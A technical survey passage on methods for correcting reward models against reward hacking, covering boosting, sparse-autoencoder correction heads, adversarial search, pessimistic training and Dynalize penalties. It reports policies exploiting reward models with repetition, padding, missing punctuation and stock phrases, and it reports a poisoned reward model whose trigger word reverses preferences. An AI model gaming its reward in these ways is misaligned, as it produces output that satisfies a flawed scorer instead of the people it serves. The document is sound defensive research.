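Trees can let a reward model treat the same feature differently depending on the prompt, as the example of the repeated chorus from the discussion of noisy labels shows. Suppose one feature measures how much a response repeats itself and another measures whether the user asked for repetition. The request belongs to the prompt, so its value is the same for both responses, and in a linear head it cancels out of the margin. The head can reward or penalise repetition everywhere, but it can't make the choice depend on the prompt. A sum of trees with one split each can't either, because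 each tree uses only one of the features. A tree with two levels can split first on the request and then on repetition, so it can reward repetition when the user asked for it and penalise it otherwise.

A real language model's embedding may already include a feature such as "unwanted repetition", and then a linear head is enough. The embedding may also spread one concept over hundreds of coordinates. A linear head can capture that pattern directly, but a tree that splits on one coordinate at a time needs many splits to do so. This suggests keeping the linear head as the starting scorer and adding trees for what it misses.

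Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) came closest to a boosted reward model in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They trained LightGBM, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees, on frozen embeddings from Gemma 2B, but they did so to compare training objectives, not to test boosting.

They first split every preference pair into two separate examples. The chosen response gets the label "won" and the rejected one the label "lost". LightGBM then learns to estimate the probability p that a response wins, and the reward is the logit of that probability,

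r = log(p / (1 − p)).

A response with a win probability of p = 0.8 gets a reward of 1.39, and one with p = 0.5 gets 0. This works as a reward because best-of-N only requires responses to be in the right order. A better response wins more often against a fixed set of rival answers to the same prompt, so ranking by win probability gives the same order as ranking by quality. Scores for different prompts are harder to compare, since an answer can win often just because its rivals are poor.

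Sun and colleagues also show that the share of misranked pairs can't exceed the sum of the classifier's error rates on chosen and rejected responses, because a classifier that labels both responses in a pair correctly also ranks the pair correctly. With errors on 10% of chosen and 15% of rejected responses, at least 75% of pairs are ranked correctly. This guarantee is weak for realistic data. With errors of 35% on each side, the guaranteed share is only 30%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

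Splitting the pairs also changes which errors the trees correct. Suppose the current sum gives the chosen response a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. The margin is 2, so the pair's residual under the Bradley-Terry loss is only 0.12. The classifier gives the rejected response a 73% chance of winning, so its residual for that response is −0.73. The next tree will therefore push that score down strongly, even though the pair is already in the right order. This correction is misplaced if both answers were good and one was slightly better.

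The experiments used two prompt data sets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, and responses from six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Gold reward models labelled pairs of responses, with deliberate mistakes that were more frequent when the two responses had similar gold rewards. For each test prompt, the trained reward model picked the response it scored highest out of 500, and the gold model measured the improvement. This selection corresponds to a KL divergence of at most about 5.2, which is moderate optimisation pressure.

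The classifiers generally improved gold reward more than a neural network trained on the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun and colleagues found that this advantage held across training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 labelled pairs. The classifiers also lost less performance as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38%, but the Bradley-Terry network did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

These results show that boosted trees can make a usable reward model, and that noisy labels do not ruin them in practice as Long and Servedio's worst case might suggest. They don't show that boosting caused the gains, because the comparison included a neural-network classifier as well as the LightGBM one, and the paper attributes the gains to the classification objective. An experiment on boosting would compare the boosted trees with the same number of independently trained trees, or track the gold reward across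 boosting rounds.

Gradient boosting can use the Bradley-Terry loss because it needs only a target for each response, which the pair residual supplies. Sun and colleagues used this loss only with the neural network, reasoning that it requires a model that processes both responses in parallel. But search engines have long ranked pages with boosted trees trained on pairs, and LightGBM has ranking objectives of this kind. LightGBM can also start from an existing model's scores, so a developer could take a fine-tuned reward model as F₀ and train trees on its pair residuals.

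Trees on frozen embeddings are less promising as a complete replacement for a fine-tuned reward model. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared embedding-based reward models with fine-tuned language models. The embedding-based models beat GPT-2 throughout and matched Gemma 2B on harmlessness. They fell behind Gemma 2B on helpfulness, where it gained more from additional and more accurate labels. Fine-tuning lets the language model learn new features from the preference data, which adding more trees on frozen embeddings cannot do.

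The savings are large, however. Training on 10,000 samples and evaluating on 4,000 took 8 seconds with LightGBM on an ordinary processor and 4,755 seconds with Gemma 2B on a GPU. The 8 seconds exclude computing the embeddings. In their 2024 experiments, Sun and colleagues needed about 16 GPU hours to embed 1.4 million responses, or 0.04 seconds each. At that rate, embedding all 14,000 samples would add about 20 minutes, even if each sample is a pair.

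A tree gives every response in a leaf the same score, so a sum of trees has a maximum score, whereas a linear head's score keeps growing as a feature grows. This limits how much the trees can overrate a response unlike the training data, but such a response can still land in a high-scoring leaf.

### A correction head on a frozen reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a student project at ETH Zürich, adds a correction to a trained reward model without retraining it. It addresses cases where the model ranks a pair of responses correctly, but ranks them wrongly after a change in wording that doesn't affect which response is better.

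The correction reads its features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that re-expresses a language model's internal state as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. The corrected reward is

R_corr(x, y) = R(x, y) + c(x, y), with c(x, y) = w · LayerNorm(z(x, y)) + b.

R is the frozen reward model's score, and z holds each sparse feature's average activation over the response. LayerNorm rescales z to a standard size. Training adjusts only w and b, which form the Residual Correction Head.

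The training loss has one term for changed pairs and another for unchanged pairs. For a changed pair, it is max(0, m₀ − M), where M is the corrected margin and m₀ is the target margin. Every changed pair below the target gives the head a training signal of equal strength, and the others give none. For an unchanged pair, the loss is λ(c_chosen² + c_rejected²). This penalty, which ordinary boosting lacks, keeps the correction c near zero wherever the reward model already works.

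The experimenters tested the head on four reward models, each with its own sparse autoencoder. For "paraphrase", GPT-4o repeatedly reworded the parts of a response that the score was most sensitive to until the reward model's preference flipped. For "added phrase", the experimenters appended a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. The poisoned reward model had learned from corrupted training data to reverse its preferences when a trigger word appeared in the prompt. The experimenters selected only test pairs that the frozen models ranked correctly when unchanged and wrongly when changed. The table gives the results on harmlessness pairs after correction. Its last column shows accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, before and after correction.

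| Reward model | Change | Changed pairs now right | Unchanged pairs still right | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | paraphrase | 20.5% | 93.8% | 87.0 → 87.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | added phrase | 81.3% | 96.1% | 87.0 → 86.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | paraphrase | 33.3% | 93.5% | 83.0 → 83.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | added phrase | 95.2% | 93.9% | 83.0 → 82.6 |
| Beaver-7B | paraphrase | 65.3% | 85.2% | 27.8 → 31.8 |
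| Beaver-7B | added phrase | 100.0% | 86.8% | 27.8 → 27.4 |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | paraphrase | 26.6% | 98.1% | 41.8 → 43.4 |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | added phrase | 92.0% | 95.6% | 41.8 → 42.4 |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | trigger word | 21.3% | 97.7% | 41.8 → 41.5 |

The head corrects most of the errors from added phrases, which come from a small set of sentences and probably activate the same features each time. Errors from paraphrases are much harder to correct because the changes are spread over many words. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the head recovered more of the paraphrases, between 52% and 82%. Those figures are imprecise because the test set seems to contain only a few dozen pairs, given that Beaver-7B's paraphrase results there are all multiples of 1/28.

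The linear correction can fail on trigger-word pairs because the trigger word sits in the prompt. It changes the features of both responses, and any change they share largely cancels out of the correction's margin. A simpler method in the same paper, which suppresses the suspicious features inside the reward model, recovered 95.1% of these pairs. Its effect passes through the model's later, non-linear layers, so it need not cancel. Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the correction head recovered 91.5% of the trigger-word pairs on TruthfulQA.

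Whether the correction improves accuracy overall depends on how common such errors are. For the Llama model, it repairs 20.5% of flipped paraphrases and spoils 6.2% of unchanged pairs. Counting only these two groups, it raises accuracy if flipped paraphrases make up more than 23% of the pairs. For added phrases, the threshold is about 5%. This calculation somewhat understates the head's benefit, because all the unchanged pairs were ranked correctly at the start and could only get worse. RewardBench 2 scores barely change, which suggests that the head also repairs some ordinary errors or rarely affects rankings on other material.

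This is a single round of error-driven training. The linear-head argument doesn't rule out this first correction, because the sparse features are non-linear in the language model's internal state. But a second head on the same features would merge with the first and add nothing, so further rounds would need other features, such as those of a different layer. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* doesn't train a language model against the corrected reward, leaving that to future work.

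*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a system that trains policies against a reward corrected by penalties written in words. A language model periodically examines the policy's recent responses and writes penalties for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to encourage. A separate judge model applies the penalties to every response. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered results on external benchmarks, while Dynalize allowed longer training and gave better final results. The gains persisted after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the behaviours Dynalize had found.

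Like boosting, Dynalize adds corrections for the errors that remain. But it looks for errors in the policy's own output rather than fitting penalties to residuals on preference pairs. Its success supports adding corrections to a reward, but gives little evidence about whether boosting would find the right ones.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of trainable weights inserted into a frozen language model. Because these weights are inside the model, they change the features it computes, so a sum of adapted models does not reduce to a single linear head. Adapters are also small enough that a developer can store many of them.

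*BoostLLM* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) boosts adapters for tabular classification. It turns each table row into a sentence listing its values, followed by a question such as whether a bank's client will take out a term deposit. In each round, a new adapter produces a logit for each possible answer, and the system adds a fraction of each logit to that answer's running total. The classification loss applies to the totals, while the earlier adapters stay frozen. To use this for a reward model, a developer would replace the answer logits with a reward head and the classification loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the total margin.

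BoostLLM also gives the language model hints from ordinary boosted trees. It trains XGBoost, another gradient-boosting program, on the same data and translates the path each example takes through the trees into words, such as "age above 30 and income at most 50,000". The language model processes every example with and without this hint and averages the two internal states.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately, so their results are more informative about boosting than most. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over nine data sets with 128 training examples per data set. Average precision measures how consistently a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones and has a maximum of 100.

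| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| One adapter | 74.8 |
| Five adapters trained independently and averaged | 76.1 |
| Boosted adapters | 78.8 |
| Boosted adapters with hints from the trees | 79.7 |
| XGBoost alone | 78.5 |

Boosting gained 4.0 points over one adapter, three times the gain from averaging five adapters with the same total number of parameters, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the improvement. The full system's advantage over a single adapter depended on having enough training data. With four training examples, the full system scored 59.9 and the single adapter scored 60.0. With 512 examples, the full system scored 83.4 and the single adapter scored 78.4.

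The result may not carry over to preference data. Gradient-boosted trees are very strong on tables, and XGBoost alone beat the single adapter by 3.7 points here, so a training method borrowed from boosted trees had clear room to improve on the adapter. On preference data with plentiful and accurate labels, fine-tuned Gemma 2B outperformed the trees on helpfulness. A bank's records also show whether the client took out the deposit, whereas preference labels have the noise and shared biases described earlier. Still, the experiments show that boosting can work with language-model components, which was far from certain because they overfit easily.

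### Chains of whole models

The largest component that can be added is a complete language model. Chen, Ai and colleagues (2025) say in *LLMBOOST* that Agrawal and colleagues had already applied AdaBoost to a series of weak language models that year. Chen and colleagues could not find that project's code and left it out of their comparisons.

In LLMBoost, models form a chain, and each one can see part of its predecessor's internal state. At regular intervals of layers, the system adds the predecessor's hidden state to the successor's own. Training also tells the successor where its predecessor went wrong. Whenever the predecessor's most likely next token is incorrect, the successor incurs the extra loss

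−log σ(β [log p(correct token) − log p(predecessor's wrong token)]),

where β is a scaling factor and both probabilities are the successor's own. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, with the correct token as the chosen response and the predecessor's mistake as the rejected one. The successor also trains on the ordinary next-token loss at every position, so that it keeps what the predecessor got right. To produce an answer, the system adds the successors' logits for their most likely tokens to those of the first model.

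Unlike in gradient boosting, each successor in LLMBoost learns the whole task, with an extra loss that focuses on the places where its predecessor failed.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on commonsense reasoning, arithmetic and a data set from China Telecom. They report an average improvement of 3.9% and a maximum of 6.6% over other ways of combining models. They also prove that adding a model reduces the mean squared error if it has the right weight and its systematic error is small enough compared with the error that remains. This condition plays the same role as weak learning in boosting theory. The proof does not show that training will produce a model that meets it.

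A reward model that outputs one number doesn't predict next tokens, so the error-suppression loss doesn't apply to it directly. A developer could still connect the hidden states of successive reward models and train each new one on the pair residuals. The method better suits a reward model that writes its judgement as text, which makes mistakes token by token.

### The cost of scoring one response

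Extra compute matters because developers run reward models very often. Sun and colleagues calculate in *Reusing Embeddings* that a typical best-of-500 study, with three language models and two data sets, requires 6 million passes through the reward model. With a 2-billion-parameter model, that can take more than 100 GPU hours. The table shows how much compute each kind of component adds to a reward model that already needs one pass.

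| Component | Added computation per response | Added memory |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on the same features | none, after merging it with the existing head | none |
| 100 boosted trees | at most about 3,000 comparisons of numbers | very little |
| Correction head with a sparse autoencoder | encoding the internal state at one layer | the autoencoder |
| Adapter | one more pass through the language model | the adapter |
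| Whole model | one more pass | another complete model |
| Written penalties | a judge model reads the response | the judge model |

The figure for trees assumes LightGBM's default settings, with up to 31 leaves per tree. Trees add almost no computation if they read the embedding that the reward model computes anyway. Sun and colleagues suggest reusing embeddings from the language model that wrote the response, which would also avoid the reward model's forward pass. This suits best-of-N, where the language model stays fixed. During reinforcement learning, the policy's embeddings change as its weights are updated, so the trees would receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

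The sparse autoencoder takes more compute than the head it feeds. A model with 8 billion parameters typically has an internal state of 4,096 numbers. If the autoencoder has 16 times as many features, its encoder has about 268 million weights, which add roughly 3% to the compute for each pass through the model.

Adapters take little memory but a lot of computation, because each one changes what the language model computes, so the whole pass has to run again. Four additional adapters would raise the study's computation from 100 to 500 GPU hours. BoostLLM's hints double the passes, since the model processes every example twice. A developer could reduce the computation by putting adapters only in the last quarter of the layers. The earlier layers would then run once for all components, and each extra adapter would add about a quarter of a pass.

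Whole models also take up more memory than heads on a shared model. According to *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, ten separate reward models based on Gemma-2B-IT take up about 90 gigabytes, whereas ten heads on a shared model take up 9.34. LLMBoost passes hidden states from one model to the next layer by layer, so the models can run almost in parallel. Chen and colleagues report 47% less delay than with a conventional sequential ensemble. This doesn't reduce GPU hours, because the models still perform all the computation.

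### When the training pairs leave few errors

A large fine-tuned reward model can fit its training pairs so well that little remains for boosting to correct. Suppose it ranks 99% of its 100,000 training pairs correctly but only 75% of new pairs. It then makes 1,000 errors on the training pairs, but would make 25,000 on the same number of new pairs. The 1,000 misranked training pairs are also a poor sample of the model's errors on new pairs, since many of them probably have wrong labels.

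Small residuals on the training pairs don't mean that the reward model is accurate. A pair might have a margin of 5 and a residual of 0.007 under a model that trained on it, but a margin of −0.3 and a residual of 0.57 under one that did not. The larger residual is the better guide to how the model treats new responses.

The simplest remedy is to hold out some pairs when training F₀ and use them to train the next component. If a developer holds out 20,000 of 100,000 pairs, F₀ learns from less data and the component sees only a fifth of the pairs. Cross-fitting, a technique from statistics, gets an honest residual for every pair:

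1. Divide the prompts into five groups, keeping all pairs with the same prompt together.
2. Train five copies of the reward model, each on four of the groups.
3. Compute each pair's margin with the copy that did not train on it.
4. Train the new component on the residuals from those margins.
5. Add the component to a reward model trained on all the pairs.

Training the five copies on 80% of the data each takes as much compute as four full training runs, and the final reward model adds a fifth. Before another round, the developer has to cross-fit the new component too, because it will also have fitted its own training pairs. This takes little compute for trees and heads but a lot for adapters.

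In cross-fitting, the residuals come from copies of the reward model, not from the model that the developer finally uses. Chance errors differ between the copies, so they are mostly noise to the new component, and this steers it towards the systematic errors that averaging can't remove. However, cross-fitting can't expose a bias that the annotators share, because a reward model that has learned the bias will have small residuals on the pairs it affects.

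Other boosting systems have ways to reduce the problem. CatBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, can put the training examples in a random order and compute each residual with a model trained only on the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues train each adapter in BoostLLM for only a few passes through the data, so that it can't memorise the examples. In the robotics method, an engineer's prior reward isn't trained on the preference pairs, so its errors on them are representative from the start. The Residual Correction Head doesn't rely on leftover errors, because its training pairs include some that the experimenters changed until the reward model failed.

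## Finding the errors to train on

Boosting on a fixed dataset can only reweight the pairs in that dataset. If none of them includes an answer without punctuation, no boosting round can correct the scores of such answers. Cross-fitting gives less biased residuals for the existing pairs, but it doesn't add new kinds of response.

A policy has no such limit, because it writes its own responses. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the starting model's responses has a flaw that makes the reward model score it 1 point too high, and that the reward model otherwise scores all responses equally. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy raises the odds of a flawed response by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so flawed responses become 69% of its output. A dataset of 10,000 pairs from the starting model would contain about two flawed responses, far too few to train a component on.

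Developers therefore have to generate such responses deliberately. They also need labels for them, although no annotator has compared the new responses with anything.

### Steering generation with the reward model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the search for its own failures. Their method, REFORM, writes a new version of one response in a preference pair. To get a good response that the reward model underrates, REFORM uses a language model tuned to write preferred answers. At each step, it picks from that model's most likely next tokens the one that gives the text so far the lowest reward, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. To get a bad response that the reward model overrates, it uses a language model trained on the same preferences with the labels reversed, and picks tokens that raise the reward.

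REFORM labels responses from the well-tuned language model as good and those from the reversed model as bad, without asking an annotator. It keeps a new version of a response only if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the other response in the pair.

REFORM starts from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which boosting would practically ignore. Pathmanathan and Huang chose them because earlier work had found that low-loss pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. A pair with a margin of 4 has a residual of only 0.02, but once REFORM replaces one response with a misranked version, the margin is negative and the residual is above 0.5. The search can therefore expose errors close to pairs that the reward model seems to have learned well. Reweighting the original pairs would not reveal those errors.

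Pathmanathan and Huang added the new pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They used two datasets on helpfulness and safety, with 42,537 and 75,077 training pairs, so the search started from about 2,100 and 3,800 pairs. The new reward models kept their accuracy on unchanged test pairs. On average, they lost less accuracy than ordinary reward models when the researchers padded responses or capitalised, repeated or misspelled harmful words.

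REFORM was better than random edits and prompted rewriting at finding good responses with low scores, but it was not clearly better at finding bad responses with high scores. The second result matters more for reward hacking, because a policy gains reward by producing overrated responses.

### Training a policy to find overrated responses

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) searches directly for bad responses with high scores. Its method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy with two reward models. The policy gets the highest reward for responses that the target reward model scores above average and the other scores very low.

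Adv-RM keeps only responses on which the two reward models disagree far more than usual and labels each one as rejected. The chosen response is an ordinary one from the starting model with an above-average score. An experiment with a gold reward model supports using disagreement as a label only when it is extreme. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.70 among adversarial responses but only −0.05 among ordinary ones.

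The search succeeded against three leading reward models. Human annotators judged 50 of its pairs for each model and agreed that the highly scored response was worse in 100% of cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. If these rates also hold for training pairs, roughly a fifth of the automatic labels for the two Nemotron models would be wrong or debatable. One model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Responses that fooled one model rarely fooled the others, so a developer can't rely on errors found in someone else's reward model.

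To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to its training data, trained a new model from scratch, and then attacked the new model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs lowered the policy's final performance, perhaps because the adversarial responses are so alike that the reward model overfits to them.

Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the experiments with a gold reward model, the best gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

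The failed attack after two rounds shows only that this particular search could no longer find successful attacks. Bukharin and colleagues point out that Adv-RM misses a bad response if all the reward models overrate it. For example, two reward models trained on data with the same length bias would both overrate padded answers, so Adv-RM would not detect the error.

### Lowering the scores of whatever wins

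Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do without labels for the new responses. They fine-tune a finished reward model against its own best-of-N choices. For each prompt, the starting model writes 64 responses and the current reward model picks its favourite. Training then lowers the favourite's score relative to an ordinary reference response, while also keeping the loss on the preference data low. The objective is

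minimise E[r(x, y_best)] − E[r(x, y_ref)] + β · L(r),

where y_best is the favourite, y_ref is the reference response, L is the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference pairs and β is its weight. The first two terms push down every winning response, including one that really is better. Its score stays high only if lowering it would make the reward model fit the preference data worse.

The experiments used Pythia-1b, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. Another language model compared the summaries with human-written ones. With best-of-64, the win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. The table gives the win rates after PPO training, with and without the usual KL penalty.

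| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while the one trained on the pessimistic reward model reached the best result in the table. That policy's KL divergence from the starting model was 114, about ten times that of the penalised policies. But its win rate was only 0.6 points higher than that of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. On this task, pessimistic training made the penalty unnecessary but didn't produce noticeably better summaries.

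### Labelling the policy's own responses

The most direct method is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses, retrain the reward model on them, and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated this with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of annotators. In each of four rounds, they had the latest policy generate two responses to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model label the pairs. They then trained a new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, on these labels and trained the next policy against it.

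The gap between learned and gold reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most variants improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked best, perhaps partly because more data improves any reward model. But the source of the pairs also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues trained reward models on only the newest 1,000 pairs, these too did far better at high divergence than the first-round model, which had the same number of pairs.

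Policies that had already learned to exploit the reward model often failed to recover when they continued training on the repaired one, so restarting each round from the original starting model was the most reliable choice.

Wolf and colleagues also averaged the scores of the successive reward models. This resembles a boosted sum, but each model learned the whole task instead of correcting its predecessors. With 70 million parameters, the average was no better than the newest model alone, but with 160 million it came close to the results from pooling the data.

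REFORM, Adv-RM, pessimistic training and iterated RLHF all retrain or fine-tune a single reward model. A developer could instead use the pairs they produce to train a new component that corrects the old model, which stays frozen. A misranked pair has a residual above 0.5, so the new component would concentrate on the errors just found. Ordinary retraining does this too, because the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss weights each pair by its current residual. A small new component would need less compute than retraining, but it could only correct errors that its own features can detect.

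### Adding penalties during policy training

Dynalize, the system of evolving penalties introduced earlier, does leave the reward model fixed and add corrections in sequence. The reward at training step t is

r_t(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (number of active penalties that y triggers),

where r is the original reward model's score. Baldo and colleagues set λ to 0.5 throughout.

New penalties enter as follows:

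1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts, with their scores from the reward model.
2. It looks for faults in responses that scored above the average for their prompt, since the reward model already discourages the others.
3. It describes a fault in one or two sentences, so that a judge could recognise it in a single response. The fault must appear under at least two prompts.
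4. A further check discards the proposal if an active penalty already covers the same behaviour.
5. A smaller language model then checks every new response against all active penalties.

Each cycle adds at most one penalty. The system removes a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

The policy was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, trained for 200 steps on each task. The table compares training on the reward model alone with training on the corrected reward. The last column averages checkpoints from the final quarter of training.

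| Task and benchmark | Reward | Best checkpoint | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval (1–6) | reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, MindEval (1–6) | with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, EQ-Bench Creative Writing (0–100) | reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, EQ-Bench Creative Writing (0–100) | with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

A developer could avoid much of the late decline by stopping at the best checkpoint, so comparing best checkpoints gives a fairer estimate of what the penalties add. By this estimate, they add 0.23 points in counselling and 3.2 in story writing, about half and two thirds of the late differences, respectively. Each method had only one training run per task. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmarks, but two other judges found similar late differences in counselling.

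Without penalties, individual habits spread through most of the policy's output. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. By the end, over 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 faults Dynalize had found in that task, and the average was more than four per reply. The policy trained with penalties averaged fewer than two. Training on multi-turn conversations, where the reward model could see the policy's earlier replies, did not prevent the decline.

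A penalty acts like a boosting component that outputs −1 when a fault is present and 0 otherwise. Boosting would choose each component's coefficient from the remaining errors, but Dynalize gives every penalty the same weight. If the reward model adds 0.8 points for asking several questions at once, a penalty of 0.5 still leaves a net gain of 0.3 for doing so. This may be why some of the most common faults persisted at low rates until the end of training.

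Written penalties can also overlap. Despite the check for duplicates, the counselling list includes separate penalties for "unwarranted psychoeducation inflation", an "unprompted psychoeducation mini-lecture" and "over-explaining technique rationale". A reply with one long explanation could incur several of these, even if the reward model had overrated it only slightly. Boosted components would avoid most of this double counting, because once one has corrected an error, little residual remains for the next.

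Dynalize can only respond after a fault has begun to spread, because it looks for faults in the policy's recent responses.

### Putting the discovered faults into the training data

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether retraining the reward model on the discovered faults would make the penalties unnecessary. From the counselling run, they picked responses that triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model. They paired each of these chosen responses with a rejected response to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty. They then added the roughly 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

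Accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a policy trained against the new reward model alone, its benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. A separate run with Dynalize found 15 faults under the new reward model.

These 15 faults overlap considerably with the original 20, though Baldo and colleagues describe them as mostly different. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists. At least six of the 15 match behaviour from the first list, such as restating a client's words before asking a question, offering a menu of answers, or explaining the reasons for a suggestion. Retraining apparently did not remove some of the exploits it was meant to correct.

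Other faults were new, including generic sign-offs and replies as short as "Night." Many of the original penalties had targeted padding, so the rejected responses in the new pairs were probably longer than the chosen ones. The new reward model may have learned from these pairs to overrate short replies, though Baldo and colleagues did not test this. A boosted component trained on the same pairs could make the same mistake, because they contain few replies that are too short.

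The experiment tested a single large round of correction, so it leaves open whether repeated rounds would eventually exhaust the exploits. Later rounds helped in the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, but their gold model labelled whatever the policy wrote, whereas the 15,000 counselling pairs covered only faults the proposing model had already named.

Penalties still helped with the new reward model, probably in part because they were added while the policy was changing. Components trained before policy optimisation begins can't respond to those changes, so a developer who wanted the same effect would have to add boosting rounds during policy training.

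### Boosting as a game

Boosting can be compared with these searches by describing it as a game between two players. One player distributes weight over the training pairs and tries to make every component's edge small, while the other supplies a component with as large an edge as possible. Component h's edge is the sum of p_i · m_h(i) over all pairs, where p_i is the weight on pair i and m_h(i) is the component's margin on that pair.

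For a finite set of components, von Neumann's minimax theorem says that

min over p of max over h of Σ_i p_i m_h(i) = max over q of min over i of Σ_h q_h m_h(i).

Here q is a set of non-negative weights, adding up to 1, on the components. The left side is the best edge of any component under the hardest weighting of the pairs. The right side is the smallest margin on any pair under the best weighted sum of components. If for every weighting of the pairs some component has an edge of at least γ, then some weighted sum of components ranks every training pair correctly with a margin of at least γ.

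The table shows the margins of three components on three training pairs, A, B and C. Pair D, which is not in the dataset, compares a sensible answer with polished nonsense that all three components overrate.

| Component | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards apparent accuracy | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rewards clear layout | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Penalises repetition | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of all three | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | −1 |

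Under any weighting of the three training pairs, some component has an edge of at least ⅓, and the average of the components ranks all three pairs correctly. The average ranks D wrongly by a wide margin, but the player who sets the weights cannot put any on D because it is not in the dataset. If it were, that player could give each of the four pairs a quarter of the weight. Every component would then be right on half the weight, and reversing it would not help. Boosting would stop until a developer supplied a component that could recognise polished nonsense.

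### The policy as the opponent

In Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, the opponent is the policy itself. Their main subject is learned simulators, in which a robot or other agent can train before it acts in the real environment. The agent may exploit errors in the simulator much as a language model exploits errors in a reward model, and they extend their objective to RLHF:

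minimise over reward models the maximum over policies of |true value − predicted value|.

A policy's true value is the average true reward of its responses, and its predicted value is their average score from the reward model. The opponent here can choose any policy in a given class, and so any response that such a policy might write, whereas the opponent in boosting can only reweight listed pairs. The other player revises a whole model in each round, rather than adding a component to a growing sum as in boosting.

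Both analyses use regret, which is a player's total loss over the rounds minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. For simulators, Dann and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average gap between true and predicted value. The limit depends on the modelling player's average regret and on how well the best single model in the class could have fitted the opponent's policies. As average regret shrinks to zero, the limit depends only on that fit. More rounds therefore cannot make up for a class of models that is too simple, just as more boosting rounds cannot correct D with the three components above.

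Their practical algorithm repeatedly looks for places where the simulator is wrong, collects true outcomes there and retrains. In five simulated control tasks, it reduced prediction error in the most sensitive regions, such as moments of ground contact, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with standard training. On one task, a pendulum, the error in sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

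These experiments did not involve language models or human preferences. The algorithm could also observe the true outcome of any action it tried. The equivalent for a reward model would be a correct judgement of any response a policy might write, which is much harder to get.

### What the guarantees require

Boosting's guarantees, such as RankBoost's bound on training error, apply only to the training pairs. A guarantee against every policy needs data on every kind of response that some policy could exploit. Dann and colleagues express this with a coverage constant κ, which requires that no policy under consideration visit any situation more than κ times as often as the training data do. For a reward model, if a policy can produce polished nonsense in half its responses and the data contain it once in 10,000, κ is at least 5,000. The guarantee allows a gap between true and predicted value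 that grows in proportion to κ. If polished nonsense never appears in the data, κ is infinite and the guarantee is void. Active search can lower κ, but only for responses that the search can reach.

Pessimistic training needs less coverage. Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection with their reward model does nearly as well as any other best-of-N selection that the preference data cover. The data have to cover the good policy used for comparison, but not every bad response, because training lowers the score of any selected response that the data don't support. The theorem assumes that training solves its objective exactly and that the class of reward models includes the true reward. It applies only to best-of-N, so it doesn't explain the good experimental result from PPO without a KL penalty.

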